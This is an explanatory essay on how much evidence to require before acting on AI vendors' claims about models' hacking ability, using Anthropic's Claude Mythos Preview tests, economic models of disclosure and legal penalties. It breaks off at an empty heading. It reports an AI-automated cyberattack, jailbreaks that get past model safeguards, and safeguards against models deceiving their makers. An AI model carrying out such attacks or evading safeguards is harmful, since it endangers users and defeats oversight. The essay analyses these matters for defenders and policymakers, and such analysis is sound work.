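# What evidence to require before acting on vendors' claims about AI hacking ability

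## What vendors claim about AI hacking ability, and who acts on it

AI vendors, the companies that build AI models or sell products based on them, make public claims about how well their systems can find software flaws, break into networks or defeat encryption. Security firms that sell AI tools, or that criticise a rival's, are vendors too. Governments and defenders often have to decide how to respond to such claims before the facts behind them are public.

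In April 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept the model off general sale but gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first. Outsiders could check very little of this. In a technical post published the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described only a few of the flaws, because over 99% were still unfixed and details would have helped attackers. They admitted that this left some claims "difficult to verify". As a stopgap, they published hash commitments,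 which are fingerprints of documents they were still withholding. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its fingerprint and confirm that the text existed in April and has not changed since. A matching fingerprint does not show whether the flaw is real or how serious it is.

Ten days later, the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". By then the White House was negotiating access for federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

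### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to make the software do something it should not, such as giving an attacker control of the machine. The maintainer is the person or team responsible for the software, who decides whether a reported flaw is real and fixes it if so.

People use "zero-day" loosely. NIST's *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, covers attacks on any "previously unknown" vulnerability without specifying who did not know of it. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from a US centre that mediates between people who find flaws and people who must fix them, lists competing senses, including a flaw made public before the maintainer has heard of it and one made public before a fix exists. A vendor's count of zero-days can therefore depend on the definition.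 For judging AI, the useful sense is a vulnerability not yet known to those who maintain the software because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had yet described. Older flaws still matter a great deal, since most attacks target known vulnerabilities that companies have not patched, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) pointed out.

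CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a vulnerability tells the maintainer privately, the two agree on a date, and they publish together, typically without the code that demonstrates the attack. This protects users, but it also keeps outsiders from seeing the material they would need to test a vendor's claim, often for months.

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, makes it a working system by adding tools, prompts, memory and checking steps. Anthropic used a simple harness for Mythos Preview. It put the target program and its source code on an isolated machine, had the model rank files by how likely they were to contain a bug, set separate copies of the model to work on the most promising files, and used a final copy to screen out trivial reports. Results obtained this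 way depend on both the model and the harness. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that weaker models inside purpose-built systems have outperformed stronger ones.

Testers rely heavily on two kinds of artificial exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must retrieve a hidden string to prove it succeeded. A cyber range is a simulated network where a model can safely try an attack of many steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such ranges, including a mock corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also care about jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards.

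### Six claims and what would show each of them

A headline about AI hacking may be based on any of six claims, and a vendor can be right about one and wrong about another.

The most modest claim is that a model finds flaws. To confirm this, someone other than the vendor has to examine the reports and agree that the flaws are real and new. This step is called adjudication, and the share of reviewed reports that pass it is the true-positive rate. Schneier and Lie argued that without the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, nobody could tell whether Anthropic's showcase examples were typical. If a model reports a few real flaws among thousands of false ones, skilled people still have to sort them.

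Finding a flaw and writing a working exploit for it are separate skills. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, found flaws well but almost never managed to exploit them on its own. Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits, yet Carlini and colleagues report that it could not build a working one for a flaw they chose to highlight, a memory flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. The evidence to look for is code that achieves a result fixed in advance when run against a current copy of the program with its normal protections on. It is easy to overlook whether those protections were on when reading a test score. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, describes two tests built from real vulnerabilities, ExploitBench, which leaves the standard defences on, and ExploitGym, which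 switches them off. Partial success is also common. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) separates "exploit primitives", which give an attacker some limited power, from the full chains that combine them into an attack.

A vendor that says its model can run a whole attack unaided is claiming much more, because the model has to find a way in, move from machine to machine, recover from its mistakes and keep track of what it is doing until it reaches a goal. Good evidence would be a trace (the complete record of prompts, model outputs, commands, tool results and human interventions) from an attack on a network with working defences. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step range, which it did in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that AISI still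 concluded the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

"Unaided" can also mean different things. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a large cyberattack carried out "without substantial human intervention", as quoted by Common Dreams. IAPS says Claude automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation. Whether the remaining human part was substantial depends on what the people did, since choosing the target and approving each break-in would matter more than their share of the work suggests.

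Vendors may also claim that a model does the work better or more cheaply than existing tools. Testing that claim requires a comparison on the same targets with the same budget, which vendors seldom supply. Cost figures are especially easy to misread. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that it was one of a thousand runs costing almost $20,000 in all, and that nobody could have known beforehand which would succeed. Axios reported a price of roughly $2,000 for each Windows exploit, but that figure covers only payments for use of the model. Rising vulnerability counts can also mislead. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 organisations in May 2026 exceeded the 2025 baseline by 262%, but warned that a surge in spending on the search, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic,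 might explain much of the rise.

Claims about AI hacking ability can seem to conflict when they are about different skills. On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic called Mythos Preview's exploit-writing a "step-change". On 4 June, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that counts Anthropic among its six members, told Congress that the latest models were not a sudden jump. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, based that mainly on scores in general software engineering and on the flaws that AI systems had found since 2024. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests that mostly measure exploit-writing and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The two claims could both be right if flaw-finding kept improving at its usual rate while exploit-writing improved suddenly.

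Claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability are the hardest to establish, because a failed test may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Such a claim needs evidence that the model failed despite strong elicitation, which means trying to get the model to show its full ability by giving it good tools, repeated attempts and a generous computing budget. IAPS reports that in AISI's range tests, a tenfold increase in the amount of text the model could read and write raised performance by up to 59%, so a tester who stopped at the lower budget would have underrated the model.

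A vendor may admit that its model can hack but claim that its safeguards prevent misuse. That claim needs evidence that skilled outsiders spent substantial time trying to jailbreak the model, and the vendor needs to define what counts as preventing misuse. A jailbreak that works on one narrow request is a smaller failure than one that works on any request, but it may be all a particular attacker needs.

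### Who acts

Maintainers can act without accepting any general claim about the model, because they can check each reported flaw and fix it if it is real. Their difficulty is the number of reports. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, after the April announcement Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs, maintainers had patched 75, and another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for disclosure. Maintainers were also receiving low-quality reports written by other AI tools.

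Security teams inside companies choose how fast to install those fixes, which systems to shield or disconnect, and which products to buy. Teams often test a patch first to avoid crashing their own systems, and many fixes require downtime. Only 15% of industrial operators in a 2024 survey cited by IAPS applied patches monthly or more often. An industrial operator can shut down a plant by rushing to patch in response to an exaggerated claim, or leave itself open to attack by ignoring a real warning.

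Regulators and other civilian officials can order faster patching, demand tests, fine a company or restrict a model. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to issue binding directives on defending civilian federal systems, and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that validates vulnerabilities and coordinates patches. Developers may volunteer powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, but the order expressly creates no mandatory licence. California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than the order by requiring large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them or face fines (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI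 safety law*).

Intelligence agencies both judge these models and want to use them. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after classified testing, which models count as "covered frontier models" subject to the voluntary scheme. The agencies had until 1 August to build that testing process. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the strongest models were by then too capable for the public tests. The NSA was itself using Mythos Preview by April, according to two sources in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), although its parent department, the Pentagon, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a quarrel over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Militaries can adopt a model for their own networks or bar contractors from using it, as the Pentagon did here, and they can also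 use such a model against an adversary.

Vendors also act on their own claims, usually before anyone else does. In April, Anthropic alone decided to withhold its model and chose who would get it. Schneier and Lie thought the company was trying to behave responsibly, but they objected that a private firm was deciding which critical systems get defended first.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

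The most obvious motive for exaggeration is sales. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (April 2025), Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells cyber-risk software, and the other two were at MIT. They based the figure on a list of 2,811 incidents, attributing 2,272 to criminal groups they classed as AI users. This count cannot show that AI drove any of the attacks. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of the groups, said the paper offered no evidence that they used AI. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reported that MIT's business school took the paper down later that year. Siegel replied that its main point was that AI use in ransomware is growing and needs measuring.

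The evidence that the pursuit of investment shapes vendors' claims is circumstantial. When Anthropic's chief executive went to the White House in April 2026 to discuss Mythos, the company had investor offers valuing it at $800 billion and was considering a stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. A reputation for having the world's most powerful model is worth money to a company in that position, but the article doesn't show that this incentive affected what Anthropic wrote about Mythos.

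On government contracts, an unnamed administration official accused Anthropic of using its "cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government" and told Axios that the tactic was working. The administration was then fighting the company in court. A colleague gave Axios a less sinister explanation for the demand, saying that the Department of Energy worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid and wants the best tool available.

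The motive that critics raise most often is influence over regulation. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) records that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to suit a company it is supposed to restrain. After Anthropic's attack report the following month, Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at the rival company Meta, told Murphy that he was "being played" (The Stack, *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*). LeCun believed the aim was to burden openly released models with rules and so shut out competitors (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). Murphy's response shows that such a report can move a legislator, but it isn't evidence that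 Anthropic wrote the report for that purpose.

Danger thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company's own framework requires extra precautions, create pressure in the other direction. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk. A watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that this rating triggered safeguards against a model that deceives its makers, and that OpenAI had skipped them. OpenAI denies any violation. It answered that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently over long periods, and it judged that the model could not. Nolan reports that OpenAI conceded it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on proxies. OpenAI also lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High level for cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, but it applied that rating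 anyway. It therefore chose caution when unsure about the model's hacking ability, but not when unsure about its ability to work independently, where caution would have meant further safeguards.

Delaying a release also costs a vendor money, which gives it a reason to play down a model's danger. Export limits create the same incentive, because a model that can't be sold abroad earns nothing from foreign customers. Lawfare cites an official who said the government asked Anthropic to postpone new models and the company declined. When Anthropic suspended access to two of them in June 2026, it described the jailbreak at issue as "narrow, non-universal". In April, it had justified restricting Mythos Preview by pointing to how much damage the model could do. Both statements may have been accurate, but each suited the company when it was made.

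## How far to believe a party with an interest

A vendor's claim may be true even if the vendor gains from it. The reader should ask how likely the vendor would have been to make the claim if it were false. If the vendor would have made it either way, the claim is no evidence. If the claim would have been hard to fake, or being caught would seriously harm the vendor, it is some evidence, however much the vendor profits.

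### How much a statement should move a reader

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 that a claim is true mean a probability of 20%. To revise the odds, the reader multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

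The numbers in this example are invented. An official puts the odds at 1 to 4 that a new model can break into a well-defended network unaided. The vendor then announces that it can. The official thinks the vendor would say so 80% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false, whether through dishonesty or careless testing. The announcement is therefore twice as likely if the claim is true. An independent tester then tries the model on a network the vendor has never seen, and the model gets in. A model with the ability would pass this test 80% of the time and a model without it 5% of the time, so a pass is 16 times as likely if the claim is true.

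| Evidence so far | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Vendor's announcement | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Announcement and a passed independent test | 8 to 1 | 89% |

Whether 89% is enough depends on what the official plans to do. That figure also depends on the starting odds, since someone who began at 1 to 99 would reach only 24% on the same evidence.

Multiplying like this works only if each ratio allows for the evidence already counted. Suppose a newspaper reports the vendor's announcement the next day. It would have done so whether or not the claim was true, so the article has a ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 2. An official who multiplied by 2 for each of ten such articles would arrive at 512 to 1 from a single press release. A blog post and a technical report in which one vendor describes the same tests are not independent evidence either,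 because any error in the tests will be in both. Many outlets repeated the figure for Claude's share of the 2025 cyberattack, but it always came from Anthropic.

Selective reporting does similar damage. Suppose the vendor runs the test in private, as often as it likes, and reports only a pass. In 20 independent tries, a model without the ability has a 64% chance of passing at least once, and a capable model is almost certain to. The ratio of those chances is about 1.6, down from 16 for a single test, and the official ends up 44% confident that the model has the ability instead of 89%.

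### Talk that costs nothing

An announcement that a vendor can make for free, which economists call cheap talk, may still carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who must act without knowing it. In the model, when the two want somewhat different things, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests, the more the receiver can learn.

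Wolitzky (2024) works through the standard example in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, and it fits a vendor and an official well. Suppose a model's hacking ability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the vendor knows the value. The official wants a response exactly as strong as the ability, while the vendor wants one 0.1 stronger. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the response and its own ideal.

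The vendor can't credibly give the exact number, because if the official believed it, the vendor would gain by overstating it slightly. But it can credibly say "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The official responds to each word with the midpoint of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. A vendor whose model sits at exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Below 0.3 the vendor does better with "low" and above 0.3 with "high", so it gains nothing by lying. If the vendor's bias shrinks to 0.02, it can credibly use as many as five grades. If the bias is 0.25 or more, the official learns nothing from anything the vendor says.

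This restraint exists only because the vendor wants a stronger response when its model is more capable. A vendor that wants as much alarm as possible, or as little, whatever its model can do, has no such reason to hold back. Wolitzky notes that if a sender always wants the same answer to a yes-or-no question, its words carry no information.

Even then, some statements deserve more trust than others. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good it sells, so it can honestly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. For the same reason, a vendor's claim that its model writes exploits better than it finds flaws may deserve more trust than a claim that it excels at both, as long as the vendor gains equally from either skill.

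Admissions of weakness are believable even from a vendor known to exaggerate. Anthropic, for example, admitted that Mythos Preview could not exploit one of the flaws used to showcase it. But vendors sometimes gain from looking weak. OpenAI's judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work independently for long spared OpenAI from adding extra safeguards, so a reader can't treat that judgement as an admission against the company's interest.

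AI vendors often want to impress customers who want a powerful model while reassuring regulators who worry about one. Speaking to both groups publicly may force a vendor to be honest, because any exaggeration that pleases customers hurts it with regulators. Officials should therefore put more weight on a vendor's public description of its model's abilities than on a private briefing to either group. Vendors can partly avoid this constraint by praising the model's power to customers and its safeguards to regulators, since these are separate claims and both can be exaggerated at once.

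### When a vendor could show proof but doesn't

A seller's silence is informative when the seller could have shown proof. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that might hold 0 to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a careful buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If the label is blank, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Since buyers reason this way, the seller does best by giving the exact count, even if it is a monopolist and no law requires disclosure.

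Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide any piece of his data but can't misreport it. Buyers assume that whatever he hides is bad news, so he shows them everything. By this reasoning, Anthropic's silence in April 2026 about the rate of false alarms in Mythos Preview's unfiltered output would have meant that the rate was embarrassingly high.

That conclusion depends on assumptions that often fail for AI vendors. Grossman's buyers can open the box and count the apples for free. He contrasts this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" is too vague. "Step-change" is too vague in the same way. A claim that an exploit takes control of a named program, in its current version with its normal protections on, is much easier to check.

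Grossman also assumes that the seller knows the quality of what it is selling. OpenAI was unsure whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level for cybersecurity, so it could not have disclosed the answer no matter how willing it was.

Milgrom's buyers can tell when something is missing, which he points out amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." But outsiders rarely know how many runs a vendor made, so they can't tell how many it left out. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The salesman then shows his most favourable results, and the buyer should assume that the others are no better than the worst one shown. The same reasoning applies to the "highlight reel" that Schneier and Lie complained of. Anthropic did better with the OpenBSD flaw, when it said that the successful run was one of a thousand.

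In both models, buyers also know which way the seller wants to sway them. But a vendor that reports no results on a hacking test may be hiding a weak score from customers or a strong one from regulators. A reader who doesn't know which motive is stronger can't tell what the worst interpretation is.

The most serious problem is that publishing the proof may be dangerous. A working exploit for an unfixed flaw is excellent evidence, but anyone who downloads it can use it in an attack. A responsible vendor with a thousand such exploits will withhold them, so from outside it looks the same as a vendor with none. Grossman's buyer would conclude that neither vendor has any. A government that reasoned this way would dismiss the most dangerous models along with the most exaggerated claims.

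Safety justifies withholding only the details that would help attackers. The number of false reports, the number of runs behind a showcase result, the amount of human help and the state of the target's defences would be of little use to them. A vendor may have commercial reasons to withhold this information, but it can't justify doing so on safety grounds, and readers are entitled to assume the worst about whatever is missing. The safety argument also weakens once users have installed the fix. Before then, a vendor can show an exploit privately to the maintainer or a government tester, or in some cases prove a claim without revealing anything else. If it refuses all of these options, readers can again hold its silence against it.

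Grossman offers another solution for buyers who can't check quality directly. A car buyer can't easily inspect how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns serves as proof of quality. A security vendor could offer similar proof by charging only for flaws that maintainers confirm, because a vendor with a poor tool would lose money on those terms.

### Whether rivals keep each other honest

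Officials can usually hear from several interested parties. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines whether competition among such parties brings out the truth when they can prove what they say. It finds that a decision maker who understands the subject, knows what each party wants and reasons carefully about it may not need competition. For a naive or poorly informed decision maker, competition is not generally enough.

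Gentzkow and Kamenica credit Milgrom and Roberts with the idea that the whole truth comes out if, whatever it is, at least one party wants it known. Claims about AI hacking meet this condition only in part. Anthropic wants customers to know if its model is strong. Rivals and critics such as Yann LeCun would be glad to say so if it is weak, but they can't prove it without access to the model or its records. If all the leading models are weaker than their makers suggest, the companies with the best evidence may have no reason to publish it, since each benefits from the belief that AI is powerful. When several AI companies tell an official the same thing, it may be because they share this interest.

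Adding sources can even leave the person relying on them less well informed. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) found that this can happen when disclosing proof is costly, because a party may disclose less if it expects others to disclose. Reproducing a rival's result takes skilled staff and a large computing budget, so each company may wait for another to do it. Paying an independent tester is more reliable than hoping a competitor will volunteer.

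### Two accusers who stood to profit

In August 2016 Muddy Waters, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), claimed that hackers could attack heart implants made by St. Jude Medical. The research came from MedSec, a security company whose pay depended partly on how much the short sale made. St. Jude sued Muddy Waters for defamation, as JD Supra recounts. Some of the evidence was poor. University of Michigan researchers reproduced error messages that Muddy Waters had presented as signs of a crashed device, and found that a healthy device gives the same messages when it isn't properly connected.

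The central claim held up better. *FDA Confirms Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of St. Jude’s Implantable Cardiac Devices, Merlin Transmitter* (Fornell, 2017) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, announced in January 2017 that it had reviewed the information and confirmed vulnerabilities. A government advisory from CISA credits MedSec with finding a flaw in the home transmitter that sends data from the implant to doctors. St. Jude validated the flaw and wrote a fix, and an outside security firm verified that the fix worked.

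None of this showed that patients were in immediate danger. The advisory said an attacker would need a high level of skill, and Fortune (2017) reported that the FDA knew of no patient whom the flaws had harmed. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA judged that the devices' benefits outweighed the security risks. MassDevice reported that Muddy Waters replied that the fix missed the largest flaws. Muddy Waters was right that work remained, since in August 2017 the FDA approved a further update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States to close flaws that could let a nearby attacker change a device's settings.

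In the second case, on 13 March 2018, a small Israeli security firm called CTS Labs announced 13 vulnerabilities in processors and related chips from the chipmaker AMD. It had given AMD less than a day's notice. CTS warned readers that it might have a financial interest in the shares of the companies it wrote about. The same day a short seller, Viceroy Research, published a report arguing that AMD's shares were worthless.

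CTS had already paid another security firm, Trail of Bits, to check its work. Dan Guido, who ran that firm, said the flaws were real and the exploit code worked, but most users faced no immediate risk. A week after the announcement, AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, acknowledged the problems and promised fixes. He stressed that an attacker would first need administrative access, meaning near-complete control of the machine. The flaws came nowhere near justifying Viceroy's conclusion about AMD's value.

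AMD's acknowledgement was better evidence than Guido's review, even though Guido was more detached, because AMD had every reason to deny a flaw that didn't exist. St. Jude's validation was strong evidence for the same reason. In both cases the accusers were right that the flaws existed but overstated the consequences.

Two well-known cases can't show how often accusers with an interest turn out to be right. The 80% ransomware figure also came partly from people with something to sell, and it did not hold up when examined. The St. Jude and AMD claims were easier to test because anyone could buy the products and examine them without the maker's permission. With an unreleased AI model, the vendor making the claim also decides who may check it.

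### Penalties for false statements

The risk of a fine or lawsuit for false statements makes a vendor's claims more credible only if the penalty is large enough. Kartik (2003) showed in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* that as the penalty for misreporting becomes small, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk, where misreporting carries no penalty.

California's SB 53 bans developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their own safety frameworks. The ban does not cover a firm that builds a security product on someone else's model.

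The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The Act's ban on false claims about catastrophic risk would therefore cover a false claim that a model could not mount such an attack, but generally not a false claim that it had found thousands of flaws or beat a rival's product.

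The law also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Before the bill passed, legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The fines apply to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. A million-dollar fine is little deterrent to a company of Anthropic's size. The prospect of a lawsuit that exposes internal test records may be a stronger one. The ban may also lead a cautious company to say less about catastrophic risk.

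Securities law carries larger penalties, but it protects investors, so a hospital or government agency that relied on a false claim has no case under it unless it also traded the shares. Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, forbids untrue statements and misleading half-truths about material facts in connection with buying or selling any security. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important, and the person suing must show that the speaker lied or was reckless. The rule covers private companies too. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a privately held shopping app, with telling investors that AI was completing purchases when call-centre workers were making them by hand.

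Anthropic was therefore already subject to Rule 10b-5 when it sold shares privately, but its stock market listing in November 2026 exposed it to more lawsuits. An investor who bought at a price inflated by a false public claim may now be able to sue without having read the claim. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 also lets investors sue over material errors in the registration statement, the document with which a company offers shares to the public. The company is liable for these errors even if they were honest mistakes.

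These rules still don't cover much of what vendors say about hacking ability. Courts usually treat vague praise as too general to mislead an investor. The law protects a listed company's forecasts if they carry adequate warnings, but it doesn't protect forecasts made in the initial offering. And in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading omissions. A listed vendor is therefore probably safe under that rule if it publishes no false-alarm rate, but may not be if it publishes a flattering rate and hides that it counted only its best results.

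## Vendors' own test reports

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published the technical post by Carlini and colleagues about Mythos Preview, along with the model's system card, the long report that AI companies issue with a new model. Seven of the system card's 244 pages cover hacking ability. Anthropic's own staff ran nearly all the tests and wrote up the results, so the two documents are a good example for working out how much a vendor's testing can prove.

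The standard tests were no longer useful. Anthropic ran 35 capture-the-flag tasks from a public set called Cybench, and Mythos Preview solved every task in all ten attempts. In CyberGym, a model gets a rough description of a known flaw and has to trigger it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the 1,507 tasks, against 67% for Opus 4.6. Neither test measures whether a model can find a new flaw or build an attack from it, so Anthropic tested the model on real software.

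### The Firefox test

Earlier in 2026, Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Anthropic had the same model try to write exploits for them. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Anthropic then turned the exercise into a formal test for a newer model, Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

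According to the system card, Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. Each prompt specified which category to start from, and the model made five attempts per category, 250 in all. For full marks, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which code from a web page should never be able to do. A controlled crash earned half marks.

The most detailed criticism came from the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. He first objected, correctly, that the target wasn't Firefox. It was Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, in a container that imitated one part of the browser. Anthropic had left out several defences, including the process sandbox, which limits the damage that code can do if it takes over the engine. It disclosed this in both documents but gave no reason.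 Against a real copy of Firefox, an attacker with one of these exploits would still need to escape the sandbox. Carlini and colleagues also described a separate browser exploit that linked four unfixed flaws and escaped the sandbox, but they withheld the details.

Ottenheimer's second objection was that Mythos Preview had not found the flaws itself. This is true, but it is a problem only if someone cites the result as evidence that the model can find flaws. Anthropic ran the original exercise to measure exploit-writing, so it made sense to supply the flaws. Using flaws that Mozilla had already fixed also made the results safe to publish.

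His third objection was the most damaging. Anthropic reported in the system card that "almost every successful run relies on the same two now-patched bugs". Anthropic then repeated the test without the crashes from those two bugs. The results below come from *Firefox 147*, a web page that transcribes the system card's charts.

| Model | Full exploit, all crashes | Full exploit, two bugs removed | At least partial control, all crashes | At least partial control, two bugs removed |
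|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | about 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |

The "181 working exploits" were therefore 181 successful runs, mostly against the same two flaws. Anthropic answers that choosing the most promising flaw was part of the task, and that Mythos Preview chose very reliably. An attacker does need only one flaw that works, but the 72.4% success rate can't be read as the share of Firefox flaws that the model can exploit. The usual margin of error for 250 runs, about 5.5 percentage points either way, applies to repeating this test with the same crashes. For Firefox flaws in general, the relevant number is the four different flaws that the model exploited. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* lists mixing up different notions of performance among the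 common faults in benchmark reports.

Ottenheimer went too far when he concluded that, without the two bugs, nobody could distinguish Mythos Preview from Sonnet 4.6, a smaller and older Claude model. The rates of 4.4% and 0.8% correspond to 11 and 2 runs out of 250. If every run were independent, two equally able models would differ by that much about 2% of the time. The runs shared the same flaws, so they were not fully independent, and the evidence of a difference is weaker than the 2% suggests. The difference is much clearer for partial control. Mythos Preview achieved at least partial control in 85.2% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0%, a comparison that Ottenheimer did not mention.

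The headline comparison had another possible problem, because Carlini and colleagues compared the 181 successes with Opus 4.6's two from the earlier, less formal exercise, for which Anthropic never gave an exact number of attempts. The system card resolves this problem by showing that Opus 4.6 also succeeded in two runs, or 0.8%, in the formal test. A reader of only the technical post would have learned about the missing sandbox from a footnote, but would not have learned about the two bugs.

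### Crashes across 7,000 entry points

Anthropic's second comparison used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests programs by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs (fuzzing). Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where these programs take in data. It graded the worst crash on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next.

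Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

This is better evidence than the Firefox test. Anthropic supplied no flaws and gave every model the same number of tries. It also ran this test regularly on its models, so it had not picked the targets to suit Mythos Preview. Low-level crashes slightly more than doubled, while full takeovers rose from zero to ten. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally likely to achieve a full takeover, the chance that all ten would go to Mythos Preview is about one in a thousand. The improvement over Anthropic's earlier models was therefore real, and greatest in the most dangerous skill. The success rate was still low, at one takeover for every 700 runs.

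Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* misread this test. The article described the 7,000 entry points as 7,000 separate pieces of software, and it contrasted the ten takeovers with Anthropic's claim of thousands of serious flaws, which came from a different search. Ottenheimer made the stronger point that Anthropic had not compared its model with existing tools. Fuzzers already test these projects continuously, so new takeovers suggest that the model finds flaws fuzzers miss. But Anthropic didn't report what a fuzzer, or a skilled person using one, would have found for the same money. It also didn't name the ten programs, so outsiders could not check the takeovers.

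### The old bugs

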